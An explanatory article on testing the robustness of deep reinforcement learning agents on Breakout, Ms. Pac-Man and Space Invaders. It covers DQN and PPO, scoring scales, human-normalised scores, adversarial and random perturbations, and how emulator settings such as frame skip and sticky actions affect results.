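# Testing the robustness of deep reinforcement learning on Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders with the Nature-CNN baseline

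## Atari agents, robustness claims and why papers test on a few games

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Much of the research uses games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, because a game has a score and a program can play it millions of times. Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders are three of these games.

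To test robustness on Atari, researchers usually train an agent on the ordinary game and record its mean score. They then disturb something, most often the picture the agent receives, and record the mean score again. If the agent keeps more of its score than a baseline agent does, they call it more robust. The baseline is often the Nature-CNN, a small image-processing network that Google DeepMind published in the journal *Nature* in 2015. The BARReL workshop paper of 2022 used this baseline on Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, and tests on a similar handful of games still appear in 2026.

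### How an agent learns a game from the screen

Nearly all of this work relies on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that runs Atari 2600 games in an emulator and lets a program receive the screen image and score and send control inputs. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). At each step, the program playing the game, called the agent, receives an observation, by default one screen of 160 by 210 pixels, and returns an action, one of the 18 combinations of joystick position and button. The reward is typically the change in the game's score since the previous frame. An episode is one play of the game, from the first frame after a reset until the game ends.

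A policy is the rule that turns what the agent sees into an action. Here the rule is a neural network that takes in pixels and outputs a number for each possible action. Learning means adjusting the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward over an episode. This is difficult because rewards are delayed. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and scores only when the ball hits a brick, well after the movement that sent it there. Algorithms therefore work with the discounted return, a sum of all future rewards in which each reward is multiplied by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point.

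Each training run produces one agent from scratch. The agent starts with random weights and explores by taking random actions, so two runs with identical settings produce different agents, often with different scores. The seed is the number that starts the random sequence, and "five seeds" in a results table normally means five separately trained agents.

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a deep Q-network (DQN) to estimate Q(s, a), the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. The situation is a stack of the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, since a single screen does not show which way a ball is moving. To learn from a step of play, the algorithm compares the network's estimate with a target: the reward received, plus γ times the highest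 Q value in the next situation. If the estimate was 5, the reward 1 and the best next value 5, the target at γ = 0.99 is 5.95, and training raises the estimate slightly. Consecutive screens are too similar to make good training data, so the agent stores its last million frames of experience and learns from random samples of them. It always acts randomly at the start of training, and later does so in one decision out of ten, so that it keeps meeting situations its current policy would avoid. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q value.

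Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, adjusts the policy directly. The network outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers that of the others. The amount by which an action beat expectation is its advantage, A. Too large an adjustment can wreck a policy that was working, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, removed the incentive for one by clipping. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximises the average of

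min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A),

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. Suppose that the old policy moved left with probability 0.30 and the move had a positive advantage. The expression grows until the new probability reaches 0.36, and beyond that there is nothing more to gain from this sample. If an update instead makes a good action less likely, the minimum picks out the unclipped term and the full loss counts. Several copies of the agent play in parallel to fill a batch, and the algorithm passes over each batch several times before it collects the next.

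Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with A2C and ACER on 49 Atari games. Even with that many games, which algorithm won the most depended on the measure. PPO won 30 games by average score over all of training, but by average score over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28 and PPO won 19.

### How Atari became the common test

Bellemare and colleagues built the ALE as a remedy for small test sets. They wrote that judging general competence on a handful of benchmark problems was "by definition, flawed", because researchers end up fitting their method to those problems. The Atari library offered hundreds of varied games made by people with no stake in the research. Bellemare and colleagues proposed tuning a method on a few games, then testing it, ideally once, on unseen games. They tuned their own methods on five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and tested them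 on 50 games drawn at random from 123 eligible titles.

DQN made the platform famous. Mnih and colleagues used one network design and, with a single exception, one set of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) for seven games: Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Three of the seven were among the games Bellemare and colleagues had reserved for tuning. DQN averaged 168 points on Breakout against 31 for an expert human player, but only 581 on Space Invaders against the human's 3,690. The larger study in *Nature* followed in February 2015. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that DQN had outperformed earlier machine learning methods on 43 of 49 games and exceeded 75% of a professional player's level on more than half.

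Other researchers quickly adopted the platform. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that most reinforcement learning papers published since the ALE's release have used it. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) showed how diverse evaluation methods had become as more researchers used the platform.

The early DQN scores are outdated as a measure of what agents can do. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, dates success across 57 games to a 2020 paper. This matters less for robustness research, because studying how an agent fails requires an agent that plays well, and a game that many algorithms have mastered is a convenient place to find one.

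### Four meanings of "robust"

The early papers used "robust" to describe learning algorithms. Bellemare and colleagues called their DISCO method "less robust" than the others because it did reasonably well on the games used for tuning but much worse on unseen ones. Mnih and colleagues called DQN robust because it worked on a variety of games without game-specific information. Schulman and colleagues defined a robust algorithm as one that succeeds on a variety of problems without hyperparameter tuning. None of these claims concerns attackers or how a trained agent performs when its input images are corrupted.

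Most current robustness papers concern a trained agent, and they most often use "robustness" to mean resistance to adversarial changes to the image. An attacker makes a small change to each observation, computed to make the network pick a bad action. The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much each pixel can change. If black is 0 and white is 1, ε = 0.01 lets each pixel change by at most 0.01. A test that alters only the image covers attacks on observations, one of five targets listed in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The others are the environment, rewards, actions and policies.

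Resistance to random noise is a weaker property than resistance to adversarial attacks. Tests with random noise measure how a network performs on average, while an attack searches for the worst case. A network can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail under a much smaller change designed to mislead it.

Robustness can also mean that the agent copes with changes to the game that it did not meet in training, such as new colours, a different layout or altered rules. The screen still shows the game accurately, but the game itself has changed, so the right action may be different.

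The remaining meaning of robustness is stability across seeds and hyperparameters. An algorithm is robust in this sense if an agent retrained with a different random seed or a slightly different learning rate plays about as well as the original. This meaning is the closest to the early usage because it describes the algorithm and its training, not how any single agent behaves under disturbance.

What a drop in score shows depends on which kind of robustness a paper claims. Under an adversarial attack, a large drop proves that the agent is vulnerable at that budget, but a small drop proves only that this attack failed, and a better one may succeed. Random noise is easier to deal with because the experimenter knows its distribution and can estimate the average loss more precisely by running more episodes. A drop on a changed game is ambiguous because the new version may be harder or award fewer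 points. Ruling that out requires training a new agent on it for comparison. Sensitivity to seeds is a spread in scores between separately trained agents, not a drop between clean and disturbed play, so an experiment with one agent per method cannot reveal it.

Comparing percentage drops in score across games also misleads. Mnih and colleagues reported that random play scored 1.2 on Breakout and 179 on Space Invaders, while DQN scored 168 and 581. An attack that reduced both agents to random play would therefore remove 99% of the Breakout score but only 69% of the Space Invaders score. The Space Invaders agent would look more robust, even though both had lost everything they had learned. An agent that never learned much can also look robust, because its score was already close to that of random play.

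### Why a few games stand in for the suite

The ALE offers dozens of games, and its creators warned against using a handful. Many papers use a handful anyway.

Papers test on a few games partly because earlier work did. The seven games in the 2013 DQN paper became a natural short list. The Atari benchmark in OpenAI Baselines, a public collection of reinforcement learning code, dropped Enduro and Pong from that list and kept Beam Rider, Breakout, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Ms. Pac-Man is on neither list, so it has a shorter history in small test sets than Breakout and Space Invaders.

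The availability of existing code is another reason papers test on only a few games. *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) studied how much scores vary between agents and between episodes, using unmodified Baselines implementations, default hyperparameters and five games. Similarly, a group that studies attacks needs a competent victim agent but has little reason to write its own learning algorithm. If someone has already published trained weights, the group can skip training, but its choice of games is then limited to those for which weights exist.

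Comparability is another reason to test on the same few games. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* uses the ALE because its results could not otherwise be compared with existing research. The same argument applies to individual games, since a new defence has to report results on the games used to test earlier defences, whatever the merits of those games.

A recent example is *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Guo and Huang built a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training so that the agent misbehaves when, say, a small patch appears in a corner of the screen. For Atari they chose Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and they say they are following TrojDRL, the 2020 paper whose attack they use. The other four of their seven games are two-player contests outside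 Atari. Against a newer attack, Q-Inception, they tested only on Pong and Breakout. They also report that the detector is robust to random perturbations, with detection holding up while the noise magnitude stayed below 0.2 and falling markedly above it. This result covers the detector's accuracy and doesn't show how well the agent itself plays under noise.

Limited resources are the reason researchers give most openly for testing on a few games. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) uses only eight Atari games, citing limits on "both compute and experimenter time". In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) argue that the resources needed to run the full 57-game suite restrict the use of the ALE and make many published results infeasible to reproduce.

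A standard training run lasts 200 million frames, which is about 39 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. Bellemare and colleagues report that the emulator can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, and at that speed that much play takes a little over nine hours.

| | 57 games, five runs each | Three games, one run each |
|---|---|---|
| Trainings | 285 | 3 |
| Frames | 57 billion | 600 million |
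| Play at 60 frames a second | about 30 years | about 116 days |
| Emulation at 6,000 frames a second | about 110 days | about 28 hours |

These figures cover one method. Comparing a defence with its baseline doubles them, and the emulator's time excludes the time the network takes to choose actions and learn from them. A large laboratory can manage this by training agents in parallel on many machines. Schulman and colleagues, at OpenAI, ran three algorithms three times each on 49 games, or 441 training runs. A university group with a few graphics cards cannot easily do the same. Clary and colleagues, who needed ten agents for every pairing of algorithm and game, left out the Baselines version of DQN because it took too long to train, even though they used only five games.

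Attacks increase the computation a test requires. An undisturbed agent needs one forward pass through its network per decision. An iterative attack refines its alteration over several rounds, each requiring a forward and a backward pass to compute a gradient. If the agent acts on every fourth frame, a five-minute episode of 18,000 frames contains 4,500 decisions, and a ten-round attack on each adds 45,000 gradient computations. That is feasible for a test of a hundred episodes. Adversarial training, in which the agent learns from attacked images, requires far more computation. A standard run of 200 million frames contains 50 million decisions, and ten rounds at each would add 500 million gradient computations per agent. Wu and colleagues also note that adversarial training typically requires substantial computing resources.

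Limited compute explains why a paper tests on only three games, but not which three it uses. To address the same problem, Aitchison and colleagues searched for the small subset of games that best predicts results on the whole suite. With five games, they could estimate an algorithm's median score over all 57 to within 10%. Their subset is Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. It doesn't include Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man or Space Invaders.

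## What Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders each test

Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders require different skills and use very different scoring scales. The same disturbance can eliminate nearly all of an agent's score in one game and barely lower it in another, even if it degrades the image equally in both.

### Breakout

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of 108 bricks, in six rows of 18. Each brick is worth 1 point in the bottom two rows, 4 in the middle two and 7 in the top two, so a full wall is worth 432 points. The player starts with five balls and loses one each time the ball gets past the paddle. The four actions are moving left, moving right, pressing the button to launch a ball, and doing nothing.

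In Breakout, the agent has to track the ball's position and direction and move the paddle under it in time. A wrong move while the ball is travelling upwards usually does no harm because the agent has time to correct it, but the same move a few frames before the ball comes down loses the ball. After a miss, the wall stays as it was and the agent keeps its points, but it has one ball fewer. The agent must then press the fire button to launch the next ball, and a disturbed agent that never presses it will score nothing more, even if it has balls left.

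*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), the *Nature* paper on DQN, describes a Breakout agent that first digs a tunnel around the side of the wall. It then sends the ball through to bounce around behind the wall, where it destroys many bricks without further help from the paddle. The network's estimate of future reward was about 17 while the agent cleared the lowest bricks, about 21 just before the breakthrough and above 23 after it. These estimates are not in game points, because Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards during training, capping every positive reward at 1, so a 7-point brick counted the same as a 1-point brick. The tunnel still increased the training reward because it let the agent destroy many bricks quickly. It increases the reported score further because the bricks at the back are worth more points.

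A disturbance can therefore lower the Breakout score by making the agent miss the ball, or by spoiling its aim so that it keeps returning the ball but takes much longer to open a tunnel. A mean score does not distinguish between these failures.

*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) presents networks that show which parts of the screen most influence them. In Breakout, one network's attention moved to the end of the tunnel through the bricks as soon as the tunnel was complete. Another's settled on the upper part of the screen once several bricks there had gone, and stayed there after the ball had moved elsewhere. Nikulin and colleagues speculate that this second agent has not learned tunnelling as a general strategy and just aims for places it has already hit.

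The same group used Breakout instead of Pong because Pong's score stops at 21, which makes good agents hard to tell apart. They then noticed that no Breakout episode exceeded 864 points. Breakout also has a maximum score, because the bricks come back after the player clears the first wall but not after the second, and the two walls are worth 864 points in total.

To remove the ceiling, Nikulin and colleagues patched the emulator to overwrite a score of 864 with 432, which triggers the game's own routine for building a new wall. They then tested trained PPO agents on the original and patched games, with five agents per network design and 8,192 episodes per agent. With the Nature-CNN, the mean score rose 5.4%, from 618±209 to 652±274 (± shows the spread). None of the 15 designs gained more than 8%.

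The effect on comparisons was larger than those percentages suggest, because the best agents gained the most. The strongest design went from 640 to 689 and the weakest from 480 to 484, so the gap widened from 160 points to 205. Scores on the ordinary game had therefore understated the gap by about a fifth. Nikulin and colleagues trained no agents on the patched game, but they suspect that doing so might raise scores further.

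A high Breakout score is weak evidence that an agent is good at Atari in general. *Rainbow* (2017) combined several improvements to DQN in one agent and compared it with older agents, including A3C, which learns from many copies of the game in parallel. When episodes began from positions taken from human play, Rainbow's median human-normalised score over 57 games was 153%, against 116% for A3C and 68% for DQN. On Breakout, however, A3C scored highest, with 681.9 against 379.5 for Rainbow and 354.5 for DQN.

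### Ms. Pac-Man

The player steers Ms. Pac-Man through a maze to eat pellets worth 10 points each while four ghosts chase her. An energy pill is worth 50 points and makes the ghosts edible for a few seconds. The first ghost she eats is worth 200 points, and the value doubles with each further one, up to 1,600. Fruit that wanders through the maze is worth between 100 and 5,000 points. She loses one of her three lives if she touches a ghost that isn't edible, and eating every pellet leads to the next level. The nine actions are the eight joystick directions and doing nothing.

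Ms. Pac-Man gives the agent much more to keep track of than Breakout does. The agent needs to know its own position, the walls, the remaining pellets, the four ghosts and whether each ghost is currently dangerous. The fixed background matters too. *OCAtari* (2023) extends the ALE to supply a list of the objects on screen as well as the pixels. The lists leave out the maze, and Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues warn in the paper that an agent trained on the lists alone may have trouble working out the maze's structure.

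Some objects also flicker. The Atari 2600 can display only a limited number of sprites (movable images) at once, so some games draw certain objects on even frames and others on odd frames. An agent that received a single frame might see an empty corridor where there is a ghost. In the *Nature* paper, Mnih and colleagues therefore took the higher value of each pixel across the current and previous frames, which restores objects that alternate between frames.

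How hard it is to find objects in an Atari image depends on the method as well as the game. Delfosse and colleagues compared two systems that learn to do this, using the F1 score, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct. SPACE scored 0.4% on Ms. Pac-Man and 87.5% on Space Invaders, while SPOC scored 90.5% and 85.2%. SPACE's low score on Ms. Pac-Man therefore isn't enough to show that the game is visually harder.

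Many wrong actions in Ms. Pac-Man do no harm. In a corridor only two directions are open, and if the player pushes the joystick towards a wall, Ms. Pac-Man carries on as before. But a wrong turn at a junction with a ghost nearby can lead to the loss of a life. The player keeps points already earned, and eaten pellets stay eaten, so a short lapse lowers the score less than it would in a game where points depend on a long chain of correct actions.

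Early agents played Ms. Pac-Man badly compared with people. In the *Nature* paper, DQN averaged 2,311 points and the human tester 15,693. Ranked by DQN's performance relative to the human, Ms. Pac-Man was sixth from the bottom of 49 games. Reward clipping probably contributed. A pellet and a 1,600-point ghost both counted as 1 in training, so the agent had no incentive to prefer the ghost. Eating all four ghosts after a single energy pill brings 3,000 points, more than DQN's average for a whole episode. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that clipping could hurt performance because the agent cannot tell large rewards from small ones. They also tuned DQN's hyperparameters informally on five games, including Breakout and Space Invaders but not Ms. Pac-Man.

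An agent at DQN's level shows little skilled play in Ms. Pac-Man, so a fall in its score during a robustness test mostly measures how much worse it has become at collecting pellets and staying alive. We can learn little from it about whether the disturbance would disrupt a longer plan, such as luring the ghosts together before eating an energy pill.

### Space Invaders

In Space Invaders, the player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at 36 invaders arranged in six rows of six. Each invader in the lowest row is worth 5 points, and the value rises by 5 per row to 30 at the top, so a full wave is worth 630. A mother ship that sometimes crosses the top of the screen is worth 200. The invaders march sideways, step down when they reach the edge and drop shots on the cannon. Three shields absorb shots but gradually wear away. The player has three lives, but the game ends at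 once if the invaders reach the ground. The six actions are left, right, fire, left with fire, right with fire, and nothing.

In Space Invaders, the agent has to dodge shots that are only a few pixels in size and clear the invaders before they get too low. Mnih and colleagues found that the last hidden layer of their network represented certain screens similarly even though the shields looked different. They attributed this to the shields mattering little near the end of a level. A disturbance that hides a shield may therefore hurt the agent's play early in a wave but have almost no effect later. The network also predicted high future reward for full screens and for nearly empty ones, because clearing a screen brings a new wave. It predicted less for screens in between.

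With frame skip, the agent chooses an action only every few frames and the emulator repeats it in between, which saves computation. Mnih and colleagues used a frame skip of 4 in their 2013 DQN paper, but on Space Invaders this made the invaders' shots invisible to the agent because of the rate at which they blink. If the game drew a shot only on even frames, for example, an agent that received frames 1, 5, 9 and so on would never see it. With a frame skip of 3, the agent would receive frames 1, 4, 7 and 10, and the shot would appear in every second one. Mnih and colleagues therefore used 3 for Space Invaders, and this was the only setting that differed between games. In their *Nature* paper they used 4 for every game, because combining adjacent frames made the shots visible again.

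Errors compound in Space Invaders. An agent that shoots less accurately leaves more invaders alive, so the formation comes lower and the agent has less time to dodge. Losing the last life also forfeits all later waves. As a simplified model, suppose an agent clears each wave with probability q and the game ends at its first failure. The expected number of cleared waves is then q/(1−q), which is 9 for q = 0.9 and 3 for q = 0.75, so a modest loss of skill within a wave removes two-thirds of the score. The same effect magnifies differences between episodes and between trained agents. Nikulin and colleagues recorded a score of 3,867±3,627 for the Nature-CNN on this game.

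### Reference scores

To compare games, researchers convert raw scores to human-normalised scores:

human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random).

A human-normalized score sets random play at 0% and the human reference at 100%. On Breakout, random play scored 1.7, the human 31.8 and DQN 401.2, so DQN's normalized score is (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), or 1,327%. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists the same value, 1,327.24%.

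The table gives the *Nature* scores for all three games, followed by the scores of two newer agents from *Hadamax Encoding* (Kooi, Yang and François-Lavet, 2025). PQN is a simplified form of deep Q-learning that plays many copies of a game in parallel and uses a network closely based on the Nature-CNN. Hadamax-PQN is the same algorithm with a redesigned network. Kooi and colleagues trained both for 200 million frames.

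| | Breakout | Ms. Pac-Man | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Random play | 1.7 | 307.3 | 148 |
| Human | 31.8 | 15,693 | 1,652 |
| DQN, 2015 | 401.2 | 2,311 | 1,976 |
| DQN, human-normalised | 1,327% | 13% | 122% |
| PQN, 2025 | 489.6 | 4,909.7 | 15,125.0 |
| Hadamax-PQN, 2025 | 607.4 | 6,968.3 | 22,258.0 |
| Hadamax-PQN, human-normalised | 2,012% | 43% | 1,470% |

From DQN to Hadamax-PQN, the raw score rose about elevenfold on Space Invaders, threefold on Ms. Pac-Man and by half on Breakout, where the maximum score leaves little room for improvement. Higher scores have been recorded. Kooi and colleagues note that agents like theirs still trail model-based agents, which learn to predict the game and use those predictions to play better.

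Part of the growth may also come from longer episodes. Mnih and colleagues stopped each episode after five minutes of play, while *Rainbow* allowed 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes. A longer limit helps most in a game like Space Invaders, where a competent agent can keep clearing waves.

The human reference score in the formula depends on who played and under what conditions. In the 2015 DQN paper, it comes from one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes without sound. Other papers use different people or conditions. The expert in the 2013 DQN paper scored 3,690 on Space Invaders, more than twice the 2015 tester's 1,652. Using the 2013 expert's score as the reference lowers the 2015 DQN agent's normalised score on that game from 122% to 52%.

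Whether a current agent matches human play on Ms. Pac-Man depends on which human score is used for comparison. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives a human score of 6,951.6, less than half the *Nature* figure. Hadamax-PQN reaches 100% of the lower score but only 43% of the *Nature* score. A claim of human-level play on this game means little unless the paper also says which human score it used.

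### How the score scale shapes a robustness result

Raw percentage drops mislead because random play still earns points. To measure how much of its learned play an agent keeps under attack, one can subtract random play from both scores:

share retained = (attacked score − random) / (clean score − random).

If an attack removes 80% of DQN's raw score in every game, the share of its above-random score that DQN retains is 20% on Breakout, 14% on Space Invaders and 8% on Ms. Pac-Man. Dividing the human-normalised attacked score by the human-normalised clean score gives the same share, because the human reference cancels out. Disagreements about that reference therefore affect comparisons of human-normalised scores across games, but not the share retained within one.

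An attacked agent can also do worse than random play, for example if the attack steers it into the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. Random play scores about 300 points in that game, which leaves room to measure a lower score. In Breakout, random play scores only 1.7, so an agent that is merely confused by the attack scores almost the same as one steered away from the ball.

The ceiling in Breakout has the opposite effect. It hides losses at the top of the scale, so a strong agent can look more robust than it is. Suppose an agent always clears both walls in the ordinary game, for a clean score of 864, but would average 1,200 if the bricks kept coming back. A disturbance could reduce its ability considerably and the agent might still clear both walls, so the paper would report no loss. The same disturbance would immediately lower the score of a weaker agent that averages 600.

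Small changes in raw score have a large effect on an agent's normalised score in Breakout, because the human tester beat random play by only 30.1 points. A single 7-point brick adds 23 percentage points, while a 10-point pellet in Ms. Pac-Man adds 0.06. Small changes in the human reference score also matter in Breakout. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a human score of 30.5 instead of 31.8, which raises DQN's normalised score from 1,327% to 1,387%.

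Double Dunk, a basketball game, is a more extreme case. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports scores of −16.0 for random play and −14.4 for the human, a difference of 1.6 points. As a percentage of that difference, measured from random play, DQN's score of −21.6 is −350%, and the score of −6.4 for Double DQN, an improved version, is 600%.

Averaging human-normalised scores can let one game dominate the mean. DQN's mean over the three games is 487%, and Breakout accounts for 91% of the total. An attack that halved the agent's normalised score on Breakout alone would lower the mean to 266%, whereas one that reduced it to random play on both Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders would lower the mean only to 442%.

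The small denominator can also be the baseline's score under attack. Suppose two agents each score 401 on clean Breakout, and an attack reduces the baseline to 2 points and the defended agent to 20. The defended agent scores ten times as much, but it has kept under 5% of its learned play and scores less than the human tester did after two hours of practice. Subtracting the random-play score from both makes the ratio even less useful, raising it to 18.3 divided by 0.3, or 61. The difference between the shares of learned play the two agents kept, about 4.5 percentage points, gives a much better idea of what the defence achieved.

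## How emulator settings change the score

DQN averaged 401 points on Breakout in the *Nature* paper. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues retrained it for the 2018 journal version of *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, and it averaged 35. They kept nearly all of the original hyperparameters but set up the emulator and measured the score differently. An agent whose score fell that much under attack would look far from robust, so a reader comparing two robustness papers has to know how much of the gap between their scores comes from settings.

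### From the screen to the network

Each frame from the console has 210 by 160 pixels in a palette of 128 colours, which takes 100,800 numbers to store as red, green and blue values. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes the usual way to reduce this, adopted from Rainbow. The emulator repeats each action for four frames. The preprocessing code then takes the maximum of two adjacent frames, converts the colours to grey, shrinks the image to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks it with the three images before it, so the network receives 28,224 numbers.

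With a frame skip of 4, the emulator plays four frames and the code keeps the last two, so half of all frames never reach the network. The code merges those two by taking the brighter value of each pixel. This keeps flickering objects visible but loses the order of the frames, so a bright ball that moved between them appears in both places. Some games show an object less often than every other frame, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of the current ALE documentation. A maximum over two frames can still miss such an object.

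Converting to grey keeps only brightness, which has 8 levels in the setup of Machado and colleagues. The network then has to distinguish objects of different colours but equal brightness by their shape, position or movement. Shrinking the image merges nearly five original pixels into one, so a shot a pixel or two wide blends with its background and becomes fainter. The network receives only a stack of four images, which covers the last 16 frames, or about a quarter of a second.

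The library used to shrink the images also matters a little. Toromanoff and colleagues used OpenCV on most machines and PIL on a supercomputer that lacked OpenCV, and the resulting images differed slightly. Training an agent with one library and testing it with the other therefore introduces a small, unintended disturbance.

The result of a robustness test also depends on where the disturbance is added. Noise added to the console's screen image passes through all of these steps, and shrinking the image averages some of it away, whereas noise added to the finished 84-by-84 images reaches the network at full strength.

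### Memorising a deterministic game

The original ALE is deterministic. Every episode starts in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always leads to the same result. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that a person's delay before starting to play effectively randomised the game. The games' programmers generated pseudo-random numbers from a fixed starting value and drew a new one on every frame, including during the title screen. A program starts playing without this delay unless someone adds one.

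An agent can therefore succeed with an open-loop policy, which plays back a memorised list of actions whatever the screen shows. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm they call the Brute. It builds a tree of everything that has happened so far, in which each node is a history h of actions and observations. For each action a that it has tried after h, it stores the reward r(h, a) and the resulting history h′. It then computes

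q(h, a) = r(h, a) + γ · max over b of q(h′, b),

with γ set to 1 and every untried action valued at minus infinity. The result is the best total score the Brute has found by taking a after h. One trial of each action is enough, because the outcome never changes. After each episode the Brute updates these values from the last step back to the first. It then replays the best sequence found so far, with an occasional random action in case there is a better one.

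The table shows mean scores on five games after 50 million frames of training, first in the deterministic emulator and then with sticky actions, where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action.

| | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
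| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

On Space Invaders, the Brute scored more than twice as much as DQN in the deterministic game. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell to 148, the same as the random-play score in the *Nature* paper. DQN's score barely changed, but not every learning algorithm was as stable. Sarsa(λ) with hand-designed image features lost 19% on Space Invaders and 18% on Asterix. Machado and colleagues trained and scored each agent under the same setting. Training an agent without sticky actions, then freezing it and scoring it with them, is a different and harder test.

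Memorisation is a serious problem for robustness tests that alter the screen. In a deterministic emulator, an agent that replays a fixed list of actions could get a respectable score without an attack and the same score under any attack on its observations, because it never uses the screen.

Determinism can also help experimenters measure the effect of an attack. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) run a trained agent twice with the same random seeds and attack its observations from halfway through one run. The runs are identical until then, so the undisturbed run shows what would have happened without the attack. They warn that running on graphics cards can make exact repetition difficult.

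### Sticky actions and the alternatives

Let a(t) be the action the agent chooses at frame t and A(t) the action the emulator carries out. With sticky actions,

A(t) = a(t) with probability 1 − ς,
A(t) = A(t−1) with probability ς.

ς is usually set to 0.25 because, according to the Farama Foundation, that was the highest value at which human play-testers could not detect lag in the controls.

If the agent keeps selecting the same new action, the probability that the emulator first repeats the old one for exactly k frames is ς^k · (1 − ς). (Machado and colleagues swap ς and 1 − ς in their 2017 text.) At ς = 0.25, the new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time and one frame late 19% of the time, with an average delay of a third of a frame. With a frame skip of 4, only 0.4% of the agent's decisions never take effect. The disturbance is mild, but over thousands of frames it makes an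 exact replay practically impossible. Applying the same 25% once per decision would disturb play much more, because the old action would then last for all four frames in a quarter of decisions.

Before sticky actions came into use, many researchers began each test episode with a random number of no-ops, steps on which the agent does nothing. Hausknecht and Stone tested this method on two neural networks produced by simulated evolution. One had evolved in the deterministic games and memorised action sequences, while the other had evolved with a random action 0.5% of the time. Starting with between 0 and 499 no-ops changed the memorising agent's score on all 61 games except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. The no-ops also considerably lowered the scores of the other agent, which was expected to cope with randomness.

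Hausknecht and Stone got better results from repeating the previous action at random, the forerunner of sticky actions. Repeating actions hurt the memorising agent as much as inserting random actions did, but had very little effect on the other agent. They evaluated each agent only once per game and condition, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than the size of any single effect.

Machado and colleagues object to no-op starts for a different reason. They point out that algorithms like the Brute still do well with them. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the evolved agent had learned only one starting position before it met others. An algorithm that trains with no-op starts can memorise a separate sequence of actions for each starting position, because everything after the start is still deterministic. In Freeway, the no-ops have no effect.

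Random frame skips, which OpenAI's Gym library introduced, make each action last for a random number of frames. This keeps the whole episode unpredictable, but the agent cannot react while an action is running, and future rewards are discounted by a random amount. With sticky actions, the agent can choose a new action at any frame. In Q*bert, for example, an agent about to jump off the pyramid can switch to doing nothing, probably in time to avoid falling.

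### What the environment names mean

Papers often identify the emulator settings only by a name such as "Breakout-v4". These names come from Gym and its successor Gymnasium, which the Farama Foundation maintains. The foundation's *Environments* and *Breakout* list the settings these names stand for.

| Name | Frames per action | Sticky-action probability |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout-v0 | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 0.25 |
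| Breakout-v4 | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 0 |
| BreakoutDeterministic-v4 | 4 | 0 |
| BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4 | 1 | 0 |
| ALE/Breakout-v5 | 4 | 0.25 |

The documentation lists the random frame skip as (2, 5), but the upper bound is excluded, so the skip is 2, 3 or 4 frames. "Deterministic" in an environment's name refers only to the frame skip. BreakoutDeterministic-v0 repeats each action for exactly four frames but still has sticky actions in the current tables.

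Most preprocessing code includes its own frame skip of 4 and is written for environments that advance one frame per step, such as BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4. Breakout-v4 advances two to four frames per step, so with the same code the agent chooses an action once every 8 to 16 frames, or 12 on average. ALE/Breakout-v5 advances four frames per step, so the agent chooses an action once every 16 frames, slightly less than four times a second.

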